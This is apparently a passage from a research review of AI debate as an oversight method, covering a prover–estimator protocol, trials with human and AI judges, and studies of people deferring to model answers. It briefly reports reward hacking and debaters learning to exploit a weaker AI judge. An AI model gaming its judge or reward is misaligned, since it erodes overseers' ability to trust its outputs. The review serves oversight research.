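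Suppose the prover offers ten claims that all have to be true for its answer to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% probability but gives no chance to all ten being true together, so it rejects the answer. To keep the example short, suppose a person can judge any of the ten claims directly. The prover picks one and states that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true, and the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Once in ten times it is false, and the prover loses 0.9:

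average reward = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover therefore gains nothing on average by hiding a flaw that it can't locate either.

This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, but the estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The prover can show that any one claim is true and gain 0.1, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the answer. If the argument needed 100 claims, the prover would gain only 0.01. An estimator could therefore reject a long, correct argument with very little penalty.

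For this reason, the guarantee for honest provers applies only to stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. If the conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, ρ is 10, so a 1% chance of error in each claim could mean up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong. In their example of a more stable argument, two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the conclusion is that most did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion.

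An honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. If both conditions hold, it can earn a positive reward whatever the estimator does. The estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even when the prover's argument is unstable, without using much more computing power than the prover. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to avoid rewarding false ones. The rejected answers may include mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs by machine.

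Their result is about average rewards in training. It doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell who is right in a particular debate, and the judge may never learn where a rejected argument fails. It also assumes that people judge the simplest claims reliably, which is in doubt throughout the research on human readers. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability. The work is entirely mathematical, so we don't know how well the protocol would work with real judges.

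### Trials with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early trials of debate, which used hard questions about long stories. Parrish and others (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer correctly. Michael and others (2023) got better results when the debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. In that study, people judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer. Khan and others (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar set-up, and their human judges were right up to 88% of the time.

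Those successes may come more from finding evidence than from judging arguments. If the judge can't see the story, a debater can supply the missing fact by quoting the decisive sentence. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. An overseer reading a reasoning trace usually has the whole argument and needs help seeing that the conclusion doesn't follow.

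Two newer trials tested people on facts they might already have views on. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true.

In one trial, half the judges held mainstream views about a disease and half were sceptical of them. Either two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, or, in a "consultancy", one copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. The judges could ask questions. Carro and colleagues used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and ten scientific topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each participant took part in only one debate or consultancy, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Both trials recorded people's answers before and after the debate or consultancy.

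| Trial and format | Judgments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics. The sceptics' advantage and the difference between the two groups could both be due to chance.

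Their detailed results also show how a single adviser misled people. Before the consultancy, people disagreed with the answer the adviser would defend in 61% of the sessions where it was wrong and 38% of those where it was right. Afterwards, these figures fell to 37% and 16%. The adviser made people much more willing to agree, but hardly any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If each disagreement counts as a flag, d′ rose only from about 0.6 to 0.7.

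It is less clear that debate helped people see flaws in reasoning. The main results measure how often judges reached the right verdict, not whether they could identify a faulty step. Two AI models that classified the debaters' methods both found conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, but inconsistencies or fallacies played a part in only 7% to 8%. The models may have missed some, but the debaters seem to have persuaded people mainly with facts.

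The same is probably true of Carro and colleagues' trial. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely paid for research into them. One debater cited the Concorde airliner, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. That reply's main flaw is a false premise, since Concorde did exist. A judge who learned this from the debate could choose the right answer without noticing any faulty inference.

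After the debate, 53 of the 92 people were right (57.6%), compared with 38 (41.3%) before. That final score is not impressive, because 92 people who guessed would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The changes in people's answers are better evidence, because 19 people switched from wrong to right and only four from right to wrong. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, about 13 or 14 of those 23 changes would have been from wrong to right. The debate therefore probably helped, even though many people were still wrong afterwards.

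Combining judgments raised accuracy further. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Actual small-group discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although people became more confident.

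### Whether the benefit carried over to other questions

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. They had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same general topic. For example, someone might read about the ban on supersonic flights and then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial or test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the questions before the debate and 58.4% on the new ones afterwards.

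This doesn't show that the benefit transferred. The later questions were different and may have been easier. The final accuracy was also not clearly better than guessing, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 67% and a p-value of 1.0 after correcting for the large number of tests the researchers ran. Without that correction, the p-value would be about 0.14, so the result is not strong evidence against transfer either.

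Part of the paper's evidence is that 58.4% is close to the 57.6% people scored when they answered the question they had read about. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the true figures could be far apart. And 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, so matching it is weak evidence. A better test would give people the new question both before and after the debate, and compare them with people who read a debate on an unrelated topic.

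For oversight, it would be more useful to know whether people who develop a habit of checking arguments on one subject also check them on others. Someone who learns that Concorde existed may answer other questions about supersonic flight correctly but be no better at noticing a missing step in an argument about medicine.

### AI models as judges

Developers would save a lot of time if AI models could judge debates instead of people. Carro and colleagues tested this with the same material and got mixed results, which again are evidence only about models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate could add little. Gemma's fall fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a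 weak judge may fail to use what a critic tells it.

Discussion can also lead AI judges to abandon the right answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but in the minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong and in the minority corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models and gave them different personas, right judges in the minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and wrong ones corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas, but it suggests that copies of one model are a poor check on each other.

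Carro and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026 that trained models through debate. Kenton and others found that debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model exploits weaknesses in how it earns reward. Wells and others found that debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Training models against an opponent may therefore favor convincing errors less, but still favor them to some extent.

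### Checking the answer or deferring to the model

In the consultancy trials, the adviser was right only about half the time, so trusting it was no better than guessing. Real models are usually right much more often, so trusting them is a strong strategy that is hard to improve on. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people in this more realistic situation in *Confirmation Bias*, using some of the same subjects as their collection of annotated errors.

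In the study, 106 freelancers each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasons, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes on online research. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that particular answer.

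The lists of suggested research questions didn't help. After hours of research, people who had the lists were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Anyone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

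Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although their confidence rose less than it did for right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Several people said they had concluded that the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it. This is another argument from ignorance, and a weak one, because a non-expert with 20 minutes to research a point of surgery could easily miss a real objection.

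The researchers had previously tried a very short form of debate in an experiment where 192 people answered questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Neither experiment tested a full debate, so the results don't show that longer debates would fail.

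Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential experiment by Bowman and others (2022), in which people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. People can get the same benefit by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest, so the result doesn't show that they can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it.

Someone who knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest will get about 65 right. A model that is right 70% of the time, on easy and hard questions alike, will get 70. If the person answers the 30 they know and copies the model on the other 70, they will get 30 + 49 = 79 right without examining any of the model's reasons. As the questions get harder and the person knows fewer answers, their advantage over the model disappears, and an overseer who copied the model this way would approve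 nearly all of its mistakes.

The conversation records fit this explanation. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had written 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People who didn't talk to the model at all did best. This evidence is only suggestive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, which people had too little time to read in full.

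Whether debate or consultancy looks better can depend on how often the adviser in consultancy is right. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, people gave the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same with an adviser that was right 90% of the time, people would be right in about 79% of sessions, compared with 70% in debate. Under the same assumption, consultancy would beat debate whenever the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time.

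But most of that 79% would come from agreeing with an adviser that was right, which adds no protection. In the 10% of sessions where the adviser was wrong, people would still catch the mistake only 37% of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, someone always argued for the right answer, and people chose it 70% of the time. Debate could therefore be better for an overseer trying to catch rare wrong answers, even if it produced fewer right answers overall.
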